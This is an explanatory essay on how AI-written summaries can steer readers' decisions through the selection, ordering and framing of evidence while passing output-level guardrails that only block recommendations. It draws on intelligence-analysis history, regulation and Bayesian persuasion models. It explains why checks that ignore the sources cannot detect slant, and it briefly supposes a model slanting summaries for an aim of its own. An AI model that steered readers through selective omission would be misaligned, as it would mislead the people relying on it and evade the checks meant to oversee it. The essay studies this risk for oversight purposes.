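# How AI-written summaries can steer human decisions past output-level guardrails

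## What AI summaries do and what output-level guardrails check

An AI summary is a language model's condensed version of a set of documents, written for a human reader. People use such summaries for product reviews, news, medical records and policy papers, and many read the summary instead of the documents. Because a summary can influence a serious decision, organisations that deploy language models often restrict what the model may write. A hospital, for instance, may let a model summarise the results of drug trials but forbid it to recommend a treatment. This restriction leaves the decision to the reader but does not control which results the summary includes or how it orders and words them.

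### From many documents to one short text

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To get a summary, a program puts the documents and an instruction, such as "summarise these reports in 400 words", in the model's context window, which is the text the model can process at once. The model uses everything in the window to compute a probability for each possible next token, the program picks one, and the cycle repeats until the summary is complete. The procedure does not require a list of the facts in the documents or an explicit decision about each one.

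*Source set* here means all the documents or reports a summary was made from. Older, extractive systems copy whole sentences from the source set, while abstractive systems write new ones, as language models mostly do. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025) describes the field's aim as distilling the key information in long documents into a concise, coherent and consistent text. Identifying the key information is difficult because it depends on what the reader has to decide.

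When the source documents do not fit into the context window, developers split them into chunks, have the model summarise each chunk, and then have it summarise the summaries. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems, calls this procedure hierarchical. An item omitted in the first round cannot return in the second, because the model then works only from the intermediate summaries. Fitting everything into one window does not solve the problem either. *A Stepwise Questioning Expert-Editor Multi-Agent Framework for Long-Document Summarization* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty of summarising long documents to the length of the input, which leads to lost information. The method it describes queries each chunk of a document for clues about the main events, so the wording of the query partly determines which information the model selects.

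### Selection, ordering and framing

Suppose a hospital committee must decide whether to stock a new blood-thinning drug, and a model summarises forty trial reports for it. At 2,000 words each, the reports total 80,000 words, 200 times the length of a 400-word summary. The model therefore has to leave out most of the material and choose what to include, what to put first and how to word it.

*Selection* is the choice of which items from the source set a summary includes. For example, the committee reads about the trials in which the drug prevented strokes but not about those in which patients bled.

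*Ordering* means the sequence in which a summary presents its items and where the summary itself appears among other material. For example, the committee reads about the strokes in the first sentence and about the bleeding in the last.

*Framing* means the wording and emphasis used to present facts. For example, "nine in ten patients had no serious bleeding" and "one in ten patients bled seriously" are two framings of the same result.

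Every summary has to select, order and frame its material, so doing this is not a fault in itself. A summary has *slant* when these choices favour one conclusion more than the source set does, whether or not anyone intended it. If thirty-six of the forty trials found a clear benefit, a summary that leans towards the drug may represent them well, and one that gives equal space to both sides is slanted against it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the models behind ChatGPT should behave, similarly calls for a model to give each position on a contested topic attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Because slant is judged only against the source set, a faithful summary of forty badly chosen reports has no slant but may still mislead.

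Every sentence in the committee's summary may be true and supported by a trial report, and the summary may still be slanted heavily towards the drug. A fact-checker who takes the sentences one at a time will pass them all, because finding the slant requires comparing the whole summary with the whole set of sources. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), a study of large language models (LLMs), measures changes of sentiment and over-reliance on the opening of a text separately from hallucination, the term for invented or false content. Both of these tests need the source as well as the summary. The sentiment test classifies each text as positive, negative or neutral and checks whether the labels differ. The test for over-reliance on the opening compares the summary with the beginning, middle and end of the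 source in turn.

A summary can be slanted without anyone intending it. Alessa and colleagues give the example of an Amazon review that begins with praise and ends with criticism; if a model focuses on the beginning, the summary will be positive. Technical limits can have the same effect. OpenAI notes in the Model Spec that ChatGPT truncates conversations that are too long for the model to process, prioritizing the newest and most relevant material, and that the user may not know which parts the model still has. A document near the start of such a conversation might be missing from the material the model summarizes.

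Slant can also be deliberate. A developer who builds a product on someone else's model can instruct the model to write from a chosen point of view. In one example in the Model Spec, a developer has the model answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the end user may not know about the instruction. In principle, a model might also slant its summaries to pursue an aim of its own. A reader usually cannot tell from the summary alone what caused the slant. The cause makes no difference to the committee's decision about the drug, but it matters for the remedy, since an honest developer will want to fix an accidental slant and a dishonest one will want to keep it.

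*Steering* is a change in a reader's judgment or decision caused by slant in a text. A slanted summary doesn't always steer its readers. For example, committee members who already know the trials may read one and vote as they would have anyway. Alessa and colleagues assume that altered framing affects users, citing the finding of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Experiments on readers are needed to show whether AI summaries have this effect and how large it is.

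### What output-level guardrails check

An *output-level guardrail* is a rule or filter that checks the text a model produces without comparing it with the source set. For example, it might block recommendations. Developers add these guardrails by training the model, instructing it, or running a separate program on its replies.

Refusal training fits the definition only loosely, because it works mostly on the request. The developer trains the model to comply with requests that look safe and refuse those that look harmful. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain why their employer, OpenAI, moved away from this approach. Whether the model complies depends on the intent a request implies, so two requests for identical information can get opposite treatment. A request to summarise forty trial reports implies no harm, so a model with refusal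 training will write the summary, and the training has no further effect.

The replacement, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, shifts attention to the reply. During training, one grader gives each reply a safety score *s* between 0 and 1, according to how well it keeps to a written content policy, and another gives it a helpfulness score *h* between 0 and 1. The reward is the product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

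A reply that seriously breaks the policy has *s* = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. The policies cover areas such as illicit wrongdoing, erotic content and private data. A slanted summary of drug trials breaks none of them, so *s* = 1 and the reward is simply *h*. Both graders see the user's prompt as well as the reply, so if the prompt included the trial reports, a careful grader could lower *h* because the summary left out the bleeding. But *h* measures how well a reply does the user's task or serves the user's goals, and a fluent summary that omits the bleeding can easily seem to do the task well. The scoring also happens in training, so it shapes the model's habits but is not a check on the summary that reaches the committee.

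Instructions are more specific. A developer can add an instruction to every conversation, such as "do not recommend a treatment", and the Model Spec ranks developers' instructions above users'. OpenAI sets a similar default for legal, medical and financial questions, on which its models should supply information and leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. In the Model Spec's example, a user asks whether to buy shares in a company called Acme. The approved reply declines to give direct financial advice, says that index funds serve most people better than individual shares, and offers to look up analyst reports and "make a bull and bear case for Acme". The rule therefore moves the model from giving a verdict to presenting evidence, and how it selects, orders and frames that evidence can influence the user's decision. The model has the sources in its context window when it follows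 the instruction, but it is only required to avoid making a recommendation.

OpenAI's terms for its customers have a similar structure. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, bar customers from offering tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. They also bar customers from automating high-stakes actions in fields such as medicine, credit and national security without human review. Both requirements put a person between the model's text and the action, but that person may well be working from an AI summary.

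OpenAI's Model Spec has rules about slant. It tells models never to steer a user in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and it lists "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" among the ways of doing so. It also counts deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as lying by omission. These rules have limits. The rule on omission covers only deliberate withholding, so it misses most accidental omissions. Developers can override the default of objectivity, except in settings where users expect objectivity, especially ChatGPT. The document also describes intended behaviour, which OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully match. Even without these limits, a rule for how a model should behave is different from a check on a finished summary. (The wording here is from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update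 in August 2026, which mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and models' clarity about their own limits.)

Such checks usually come from classifiers, separate models that judge a piece of text. Traditional classifiers learn from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that this kind of classifier isn't given the policy behind the labels and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common. OpenAI's newer gpt-oss-safeguard models take a written policy along with the content to judge, and return a conclusion and the reasoning for it. A hospital could write a policy such as "flag any text that recommends for or against a treatment" and run every summary through the classifier before a doctor reads it. The classifier would probably catch "patients should receive the drug", but it would have no reason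 to flag a summary that only describes thirty successful trials in neutral prose.

Some classifiers receive only the reply. Others, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls exchange classifiers, judge the reply together with the conversation that led to it. If the user pasted the trial reports into that conversation, an exchange classifier has access to them, but it doesn't necessarily check the summary against them. Cunningham and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, trained their classifiers to recognise dangerous content about chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, and the conversation helps reveal danger that the reply alone would hide. That training doesn't cover whether a summary leaves out evidence about bleeding. A developer could write a policy requiring summaries to represent their sources fairly, but a classifier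 applying it would have a different and harder task, and would no longer be an output-level guardrail as defined above.

### The parallel with intelligence analysis

Governments have divided work in a similar way for decades. In intelligence, an *analyst* assesses the evidence and a *policymaker* decides what to do, and the profession expects analysts to inform the decision without arguing for a policy. The US rule is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. It says that assessments must not be shaped for "advocacy of a particular audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint". Much as with the hospital committee, a busy reader has far more material than they can get through, and the writer may describe it but not recommend a decision.

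The directive also does more than ban advocacy. Analysts must draw on all relevant information and acknowledge significant evidence against their judgments, which limits selection. They must put the main message up front, which fixes part of the ordering. The directive even standardises some of the wording, so that "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 per cent. ODNI evidently did not think a ban on advocacy was enough. Its later directive on AI, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, refers questions of analytic bias back to these rules. The CIA has already produced a report wholly by AI, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026).

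The parallel is weaker in other respects. Superiors or policymakers can make it uncomfortable for an analyst to write certain things. The directive provides for an ombuds, an independent official to whom analysts can bring complaints about politicisation in confidence, without fear of reprisal. A language model has no career to protect, and pressure on its summaries comes through training and developers' instructions, which such a complaints procedure does little to address. A model's summaries can also reach far more people. An analyst's habits affect the officials who read that analyst's work, whereas OpenAI describes systems that interact with hundreds of millions of users, so one small, consistent slant could affect a vast number of unrelated decisions.

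Unlike a human analyst, a model can assess the same reports again with no memory of its first assessment. In minutes, a researcher can shuffle the documents, change one word of the instruction, or give the same sources to a rival model, and then compare the results. Such tests can reveal in an afternoon a slant that would take a historian years to establish in an analyst's work. The history of intelligence is therefore a better guide to how policymakers respond to selected evidence than to why a model selects particular evidence.

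### Three views of the risk

People disagree about how much this matters. Some think a ban on recommendations is enough, because the human still makes the decision and is responsible for it, and ordinary care in using a summary will deal with any remaining problems. Others think that choosing the evidence shapes the decision, so a model that never recommends anything can still determine the outcome through what it includes and how it words it. A third group doubts that summaries have such power, arguing that decision-makers are hard to steer because they already have convictions, interests and other sources of information.

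## The case that a ban on recommendations is enough

People who think a ban on recommendations is enough argue that it keeps humans responsible for their decisions. If a hospital committee stocks a drug after reading an AI summary of its trials, the members made the decision and have to answer for it. They can ask for the full trial reports, consult a colleague or wait for more evidence. A model that told them what to do would weaken that responsibility, because they could blame its advice afterwards, which they can't do if it only presents evidence.

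Officials who use intelligence reason in much the same way. In *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, Davis (2003) recounts how officials have reminded analysts that the president will call in the policymaker, not the analyst, to answer for a judgment that proves wrong. Policymakers therefore insist on the final word about things nobody can know for certain, such as what a foreign leader will do next. Davis advises analysts to accept this as a proper part of the policymaker's job.

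A ban on recommendations is also fairly easy to test. A hospital can have the model write a thousand summaries and ask two people to mark every sentence that tells the reader what to do. They will disagree about some sentences, such as "the evidence supports wider use", but a clearer rule can settle most of those cases, and the hospital can then track the failure rate over time. Slant is much harder to measure. Reviewers would have to read all forty trial reports, decide how much the bleeding matters and compare the summary with that judgment, and two competent doctors might disagree for good reasons.

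Defenders of the simple ban also worry about what would replace it. A guardrail on emphasis needs a standard of correct emphasis, which somebody has to write. If a developer requires every summary to open with side effects, it has made an editorial decision for every hospital that uses the product, and the doctors may never learn of it. The right emphasis can also depend on the reader. Davis explains that analysts who put the odds of a development at about one in four tend to call it unlikely and move on, while a policymaker pursuing a goal may find the same odds good enough to keep trying. A filter that enforced either group's emphasis would look slanted to the other.

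Governments have another reason to resist such a filter, since a private company might control it. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, as warning that the agency "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to constrain its use of AI. The remark followed a dispute over Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and was not about summaries. Still, an agency that objects to a supplier's limits on use would probably also object to a supplier's views on which evidence deserves attention. This objection is stronger against filters that block or rewrite a summary than against a check that only shows readers what the summary left out, because readers can ignore the check.

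### Kent's separation of analysis from policy

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who worked in US intelligence during the Second World War, made the best-known case for keeping evidence separate from decisions in *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949). Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* calls the book probably the most influential ever written on US intelligence analysis. Kent had resigned in 1946 because the State Department took over the wartime research unit and scattered its staff among the bureaus that made policy.

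In Kent's scheme, analysts make sure that the people who set objectives, draft policy and carry out operations are well informed, and draw their attention to "the stubborn fact they may be neglecting". Analysts do not do those three jobs themselves. If policymakers ask, analysts may also "analyze alternative courses without indicating choice". That last condition is very close to the rule the hospital gives its model.

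Kent didn't rely on the condition alone. He also wanted analysts to work in an organisation separate from the policymakers they served, and to use every means of learning what those policymakers needed. He conceded that analysts being too far from policy was a greater danger than their being too close. He thought good management could fix most of the problems of closeness, such as bosses wasting analysts' time on trivial questions, but he saw no cure except separation for the influence of a boss's wishes on an analyst's conclusions. By "policy" here, Kent meant something humbler than official US policy, and one of his words for it was "slant".

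According to Gomez (2023), in *Intelligence and Policymaking*, many American officials in the 1950s had a related reason for separating analysts from policy: they felt that anyone who thought about policy options would always select facts to support the option they preferred. On this reasoning, keeping analysts away from recommendations protects the evidence as well as the decision, because an analyst with no policy to promote has less reason to slant the facts.

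The argument is weaker for language models because Kent moved analysts away from the source of the pressure, while an output-level guardrail leaves the pressure in place and restricts only what the model may write. If a model's training or a developer's instructions make it favour the blood-thinning drug, a ban on recommendations removes the sentence "patients should receive the drug" but not the preference, which can still affect which trials the model chooses.

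In an essay published in 1968, a year after he retired from the CIA, Kent gave a different reason to trust the arrangement, which was that policymakers would catch analysts who cheated. He compared an intelligence estimate to a pyramid, with facts at the base and reasoning that rises from them to a conclusion. He admitted that some analysts, when they dislike the conclusion they see coming, go back and rebuild the argument with facts they had earlier dismissed. Kent expected a disappointed policymaker to check the base for weak facts and for sound ones the analyst had left out. Analysts caught this way would lose credibility with that policymaker and with other readers. So he told analysts to aim at being relevant and believed, and to let influence come third.

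This is probably the best argument for thinking a ban is enough, since it allows for slant and identifies a penalty for it. The penalty affects only writers with a reputation to lose, and only when readers can inspect the underlying facts. Kent thought many readers could, because analysts routinely shared their factual material with people outside intelligence, and a studious policymaker could reason from it as well as the analysts did.

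### Kendall's objection

Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly run the Latin American branch of the CIA's research office, reviewed Kent's book in *The Function of Intelligence* (1949). He welcomed it as a basis for public debate but rejected much of its theory. In a passage that Davis quotes, Kendall argued that the most crucial part of intelligence work was to give elected leaders the knowledge that determines the "pictures" in their heads of the world they act on, a phrase he took from the journalist Walter Lippmann. If he was right, analysts influence decisions even when they supply only evidence, because leaders choose among the actions that make sense in the picture they have.

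Kendall also thought that the intelligence agencies were preoccupied with prediction. He complained that they treated the future as "a tape all printed up inside a machine", which analysts read out to planners. He wanted them to make contingent predictions instead of absolute ones. An absolute prediction would be that General de Gaulle will come to power in France six months from today. A contingent one would list the factors that will determine whether and when he does, and explain how outside action can affect each.

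A filter that blocks recommendations would let the contingent version through, because it contains none. But that version still shows the policymaker what to try to influence. If the analyst lists French trade and leaves out the French army, the policymaker will think about trade. Kendall saw this as a service to elected leaders and wanted more of it. He objected that intelligence reports never considered alternatives to current US policy, because officials classed such questions as domestic.

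Kendall's objection therefore weakens one part of the case for a simple ban, because it makes it hard to argue that evidence without advice leaves a decision unaffected. It leaves another part intact, because he did not propose that anyone police analysts' emphasis. He proposed bringing analysts closer to elected leaders, who would direct the work and answer for the results.

Later critics have mostly sided with Kendall on how close analysts should be to policymakers. Brown (2020), in *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?*, asks whether Kent's stress on academic objectivity has reduced the influence of intelligence. Gomez argues that separating analysts from policymakers has fostered a strong ethic of objectivity but made analysis increasingly irrelevant to policy, and proposes placing analysts inside policy offices. Gomez also finds no evidence that organisational separation stops policymakers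 from distorting analysts' conclusions.

Official thinking has moved partway toward letting analysts assess policy options. Davis considers it professional for them to identify possible actions and weigh the costs and benefits, as long as policymakers make the choice and bear the responsibility. An AI summary could do the same without breaking a ban on recommendations. But when one option comes out clearly ahead, the reader hardly needs a recommendation to choose it.

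### Directive 203 and the CIA's plans

Intelligence Community Directive 203, the ODNI directive on analytic standards, keeps Kent's separation in a modified form. Its rule against advocacy does not expressly ban recommendations. The directive also requires analysts to add value by addressing matters such as "factors affecting opportunities for action", which is close to what Kendall asked for in 1949.

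Objectivity requires analysts to be aware of their own assumptions and to use techniques that reveal and reduce bias. They must also describe the quality of their sources, give plausible alternative explanations, and separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. A policymaker reading such a report can tell the evidence from the analyst's reasoning, and can reject the reasoning while still using the evidence.

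Each agency must also regularly review its finished reports against these standards. The reviewers police emphasis in just the way that defenders of a simple ban fear, but US intelligence has accepted them. Davis concedes that analysts have slanted their work and will probably do so again, which gives the agencies a reason to accept such review. A defender can still reply that trained reviewers who know the subject and answer to a superior are very different from an automatic filter. The directive is evidence that professionals consider emphasis worth policing, but it doesn't show that software can do it well.

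In the 9 April 2026 speech that revealed the CIA's first fully AI-written report, Ellis said the agency would build AI "co-workers" into all of its analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor. He also said that humans would continue to make the important decisions, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

Defense One quotes Ellis as saying that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". He said it will help to draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the profession's standards, as well as sort incoming material and flag trends for analysts to review. Key judgments are the main conclusions of an assessment, so whoever drafts them chooses what to include and how to frame it. Sorting affects what analysts look at before any drafting starts. Under this plan, a human would still make every important decision,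 but after reading material that AI had helped to choose and word.

A model that compared drafts with the standards would also be doing an editor's work, and how reliably models can do that needs testing. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade, which would give each officer more machine-written text to review. The agency's leaders accept some risk. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, quotes the director, John Ratcliffe, as saying that no approach to new technology is risk-free and that the agency has to move fast.

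### How the law treats preparation and advice

European law draws a similar line between preparing a decision and making it. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including systems that help judges research facts and law. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies in four situations, one of which is when the system performs a preparatory task for an assessment. It never covers systems that profile people.

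A program that indexes or translates documents for a judge easily fits the preparatory category, but one that summarises them is harder to classify. If a preparatory purpose is enough, the program is exempt from the high-risk duties however much its summaries sway the judge. If the words about material influence set a separate test, the program could lose its exemption when a slanted summary changes the outcome, even if it never recommends a verdict. The Act's preamble supports the second reading, since it describes an exempt system as one with no impact on the substance of the decision. On either reading, lawmakers assumed that a person makes a real assessment after the preparation rather than just adopting its result.

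Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, US law has excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device, even if it makes recommendations. Among other conditions, the developer must intend clinicians to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explained this condition in guidance it issued in 2022 and revised in January 2026. In the 2022 version, the FDA asked developers to describe in plain language the data and logic behind a recommendation, and to point out missing information about the patient. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions, which it considered more likely when a clinician has little time.

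Unlike a ban on recommendations, the American test permits them if the reader can check the basis for them. By that logic, a recommendation to stock the drug that comes with its reasoning and all forty trial reports is safer than a neutral summary that omits the bleeding and gives the reader no way to find the reports. The test assumes that the clinician has the training, access and time to evaluate the basis.

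### The reader's independent judgment

A ban on recommendations is enough only if the reader can judge the evidence independently of the summary. Senior policymakers sometimes can, because they talk directly with foreign governments, read the news and hear from many advisers. Gomez describes intelligence as one source among many for them. One official quoted by Davis compared policymakers to surgeons, who don't last long if they ignore what they see after cutting the patient open. The comparison fits readers of a summary less well, because they see someone else's description of the evidence rather than the evidence itself.

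In *AI and expertise*, Martin, a CIA-published counterintelligence analyst who writes under a pen name, defines intelligence as decision-makers' delegation of "their senses and sense-making" to a service. They delegate because they cannot attend another government's meetings or watch its missile sites themselves, and cannot process everything the service collects. They therefore have little to compare a summary with.

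Kent's 1968 essay allowed for such readers. Besides the experts who would agree with an estimate or attack it, he described officials who had only a layman's knowledge but still had to take part in the decision. He said this group often included the president. He expected the experts' debate to protect these officials, because someone in the room would know the subject well enough to notice a missing fact. The hospital committee has no such person if everyone on it has read the same AI summary and nobody has read the trial reports.

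## The case that choosing the evidence shapes the decision

One argument that choosing the evidence shapes the decision would apply even to a perfectly designed output-level guardrail. A summary containing only true statements can represent one set of sources fairly and misrepresent another. Because the guardrail checks only the summary and not its sources, it must either pass the summary in both cases or block it in both.

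### Why a checker needs the sources

Suppose a model could write the same summary *t* from source set A, which *t* represents well, or from source set B, which it does not. An output-level guardrail takes only *t* as input, so it gives the same result in both cases. Passing *t* lets through a slanted summary of B, while blocking it rejects a fair summary of A. A guardrail that decides partly at random does no better, because it blocks both summaries with the same probability. A more capable classifier would not help either, since its input lacks the information that separates the two cases.

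The argument covers only texts that could fairly represent some realistic set of sources. A filter can catch a summary that calls a drug's critics hysterical, because that wording would be unfair to almost any collection of trials. A classifier that retains information about the trials from its training has, in effect, access to some of the sources. A checker that compares thousands of summaries from one model might detect that nearly all of them favour new drugs, but it would need the sources to determine whether the trials did too.

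If the checker sees the sources as well as the summary, it can pass a summary of source set A and block an identical summary of source set B. This defeats the formal argument but leaves the practical problem of whether a person or a program can weigh forty trial reports well enough to find the slant.

A simpler measure would be to require every summary to include the number of reports it drew on and the number supporting each side. Honest summaries of A and B would then differ. But a checker without the sources could not verify the counts, so the measure depends on the model counting correctly.

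### Ten reports on a possible attack

A small example shows how much selection can do. A policymaker has to judge whether a neighbouring country is about to attack, and at first considers an attack as likely as not, which means odds of 1:1. Ten reports bear on the question. They are independent, so none repeats or relies on another. Five of them are alarming, and each of these doubles the odds, because such a report is twice as likely to turn up if an attack is coming as if none is. The other five are reassuring, and each halves the odds. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, says to multiply:

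1 × 2⁵ × (½)⁵ = 1

The full set leaves the odds at 1:1, or 50 per cent. Now suppose an AI summary has room for five reports and covers four alarming ones and one reassuring one. A reader who trusts it calculates:

1 × 2⁴ × ½ = 8

Odds of 8:1 are a probability of about 89 per cent. If the policymaker would mobilise troops at any probability above 75 per cent, the selection of evidence has changed the decision, even though the summary includes some opposing evidence, makes no recommendation and may be accurate in every sentence.

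The same summary would be exactly right for a different set of sources. If the sources were the five reports it covers plus five with no bearing on the attack, such as reports about the harvest, all ten together would give odds of 8:1, the same as the summary. A guardrail that checks only the summary can't distinguish this case from one where the omitted reports change the odds.

The summary also does not show that anyone wanted it to be alarming. A random choice of five of the original ten reports would include four alarming ones and one reassuring one about 10 per cent of the time.

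Selecting evidence also means choosing which details about the sources to include. Suppose the four alarming reports in the summary all came from one informant who made a single observation. Together they should double the odds only once, and the reassuring report then brings the odds back to 1:1. A summary that omits their common origin leads the reader to count one observation four times.

### What ordering and framing add

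The order of the evidence matters for people who stop reading early or are subject to anchoring, in which the first information they receive influences their later judgments. It has no effect on someone who reads everything and follows Bayes's rule, because multiplying the same numbers in a different order gives the same result. A summary could cover all ten reports but put the five alarming ones first. A policymaker who reads only the first three gets odds of 2 × 2 × 2, or 8:1, the same as from the selective summary. Another might read all ten but give the five reassuring reports half their proper weight, so that each multiplies the odds by about 0.71 instead of 0.5, and end at about 5.7:1, or 85 per cent. The half weight is invented, and only experiments can show how strongly real readers anchor.

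Framing changes how much each report seems to prove. "Troops are massing near the border" and "troops have gathered near the border" can describe the same satellite photograph, but a reader may take the first as stronger evidence of an attack. If the wording makes each alarming report seem to triple the odds instead of doubling them, the complete set of ten gives odds of 3⁵ × (½)⁵, or about 7.6:1, which is a probability of 88 per cent. With the selective summary, the same wording gives 3⁴ × ½, or 40.5:1, which is nearly 98 per cent.

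A text-only filter is more likely to catch framing than selection, because loaded words appear in the text. It would still have difficulty with "massing", which is sometimes the accurate word.

### Persuading a reader who knows the rules

All these readers trusted the summary. Someone who knew that it leaned towards alarm could discount it, but the choice of evidence can sometimes sway even an informed reader. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed this in *Bayesian Persuasion*. They studied a sender who chooses what information a perfectly rational receiver will get, while the receiver knows exactly how and why the sender chose it.

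In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants correct verdicts, so he convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50 per cent. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness, but must then report the full result honestly.

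With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, because any given defendant is probably innocent. A perfect investigation would lead to conviction in 30 per cent of cases. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Among 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that half of these 60 people are innocent, so the probability of guilt is exactly at the 50 per cent threshold. In the model, the judge breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour and therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants. The judge understands how the investigation works but cannot do better, because acquitting all 60 would produce as many errors as convicting them.

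The investigation also doesn't make the judge more accurate. The judge would have been right in 70 cases out of 100 by acquitting everyone. With the investigation, the judge convicts 60 people, 30 of them correctly, and correctly acquits the other 40, which again makes 70 correct decisions.

Bayes's rule requires only that the judge's beliefs average out to the starting 30 per cent. They do here, because the judge puts the probability of guilt at 50 per cent in 60 per cent of cases and at zero in the other 40 per cent. The prosecutor can choose any distribution of beliefs that meets this constraint. The highest achievable conviction rate is therefore the starting probability divided by the threshold for conviction, here 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60 per cent. A judge who insisted on 90 per cent certainty would convict only a third of defendants, barely more than the 30 per cent convicted after a perfect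 investigation. The sender has most to gain when the receiver is undecided enough to act on modest evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that a sender can generally benefit if the receiver would not already take the sender's preferred action and if small changes in belief would not change what the receiver does.

They prove that whatever a sender can achieve by supplying information, the sender could also achieve by recommending an action that the receiver always chooses to follow. In the prosecutor example, "the test was incriminating" and "convict" have the same effect, so a ban on recommendations such as "convict" would leave the conviction rate at 60 per cent.

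An AI summary only partly fits the prosecutor example. An AI model with fixed training and instructions resembles the prosecutor's investigation in that it amounts to a rule for turning any set of sources into a text. But the judge knows the rule, while readers of AI summaries rarely do. The prosecutor also cannot hide a result, whereas an AI model can leave out a report it has processed. Both differences give an AI summary more scope to steer its readers than the prosecutor has to steer the judge. However, the 60 per cent figure is the best outcome for a sender who has calculated how to reach a goal. An accidental slant is not calculated and may push readers in different directions on different days.

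### When a sceptical reader forces disclosure

An older result in economics suggests, by contrast, that withholding evidence can fail to sway a decision. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analysed sellers who know more than their buyers. A sceptical buyer treats silence as bad news, which can force a seller to reveal everything. Economists call this unravelling.

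Suppose drug companies have private safety grades from 1 to 5, all equally common, and may publish them or stay silent. If nobody published, hospitals would assume an average grade of 3, so companies with a 4 or a 5 would gain by publishing. Once they did, the silent companies would average 2, so those with a 3 would publish. The remaining silent companies would average 1.5, so those with a 2 would publish too. Hospitals could then conclude that any silent company had a 1.

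Milgrom proves the general result for a salesman on commission who has several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can always disclose everything, so he will hide something only if the buyer's opinion of the product ends up at least as high as it would with full disclosure. But a rational buyer's opinions are right on average. If they were too high for some sets of data, they would be too low for others, and in those cases the salesman would have disclosed everything. So the buyer ends up with the same opinion as under full disclosure. Vague claims don't help the salesman either. If he says a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer infers that it barely meets it.

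If readers of AI summaries reasoned in this way, omission would be much less dangerous. The result depends on several conditions, however:

- The sender cannot lie. Milgrom's salesman may conceal data but not misreport it, perhaps because of laws on truth in advertising. Checking a summary's sentences one at a time can bring it close to this condition.
- The reader can detect that something is missing. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". A summary always leaves out most of its source set, so an omission is no warning sign in itself.
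- Disclosure is free and the reader can take in all of it. People ask for summaries because they can't.
- The reader knows what the sender wants. A salesman on commission obviously wants to sell, but readers of an AI summary usually can't tell which way it leans, if it leans at all.
- The sender knows what the reader would count as good news. When a sender is unsure of this, staying silent can be safer, as Bond and Zeng, in *Silence is Safest*, argue. They also cite a finding that the restaurants with the best hygiene ratings did not disclose them, while somewhat less highly rated ones did.
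- The reader thinks about the missing evidence and draws the right conclusion from it.

Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data, as is normal with a summary. If there are *N* pieces of data and the buyer can absorb *k*, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the *k* most favourable. The buyer expects this and assumes that everything else is no better than the worst item reported. This scepticism protects the buyer from being too optimistic on average, but it no longer makes the salesman disclose the remaining data.

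Even that protection requires the reader to know the direction of the slant. In the example of the possible attack, consider a policymaker who knows that there were ten reports and sees a summary of four alarming ones and one reassuring one. What the policymaker should conclude depends on how the model picked the five. (The last row assumes that a report has a two-in-three chance of being alarming if an attack is coming and a one-in-three chance if none is, which matches the doubling and halving above.)

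| How the policymaker thinks the model chose | Inference about the five missing reports | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| At random | They add nothing to the five shown | 89% |
| It took the most alarming reports | All five are reassuring | 20% |
| It took the most reassuring reports | All five are alarming | 99.6% |
| Any of these three, with equal probability | Uncertain | 64% |

Together, the ten reports give 50 per cent, a figure that appears in no row. The reader who suspects alarmism overcorrects, because the model included one reassuring report although a fifth alarming one was available. A reader who suspects a slant but doesn't know its direction can't correct for it well. This uncertainty also weakens the incentive to disclose. Drug companies publish their grades because hospitals predictably mark down those that stay silent, but a developer faces no such pressure when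 readers don't know which way its summaries lean. A rival source with the opposite interest might supply the missing reports, which is one reason courts hear both sides.

Unravelling also doesn't help with evidence that nobody collected. The prosecutor in the other example hides no results and gains an advantage entirely by choosing which tests to run. A search program that selects which documents a model summarises has a similar influence, and a reader will not detect it by checking the summary for omissions.

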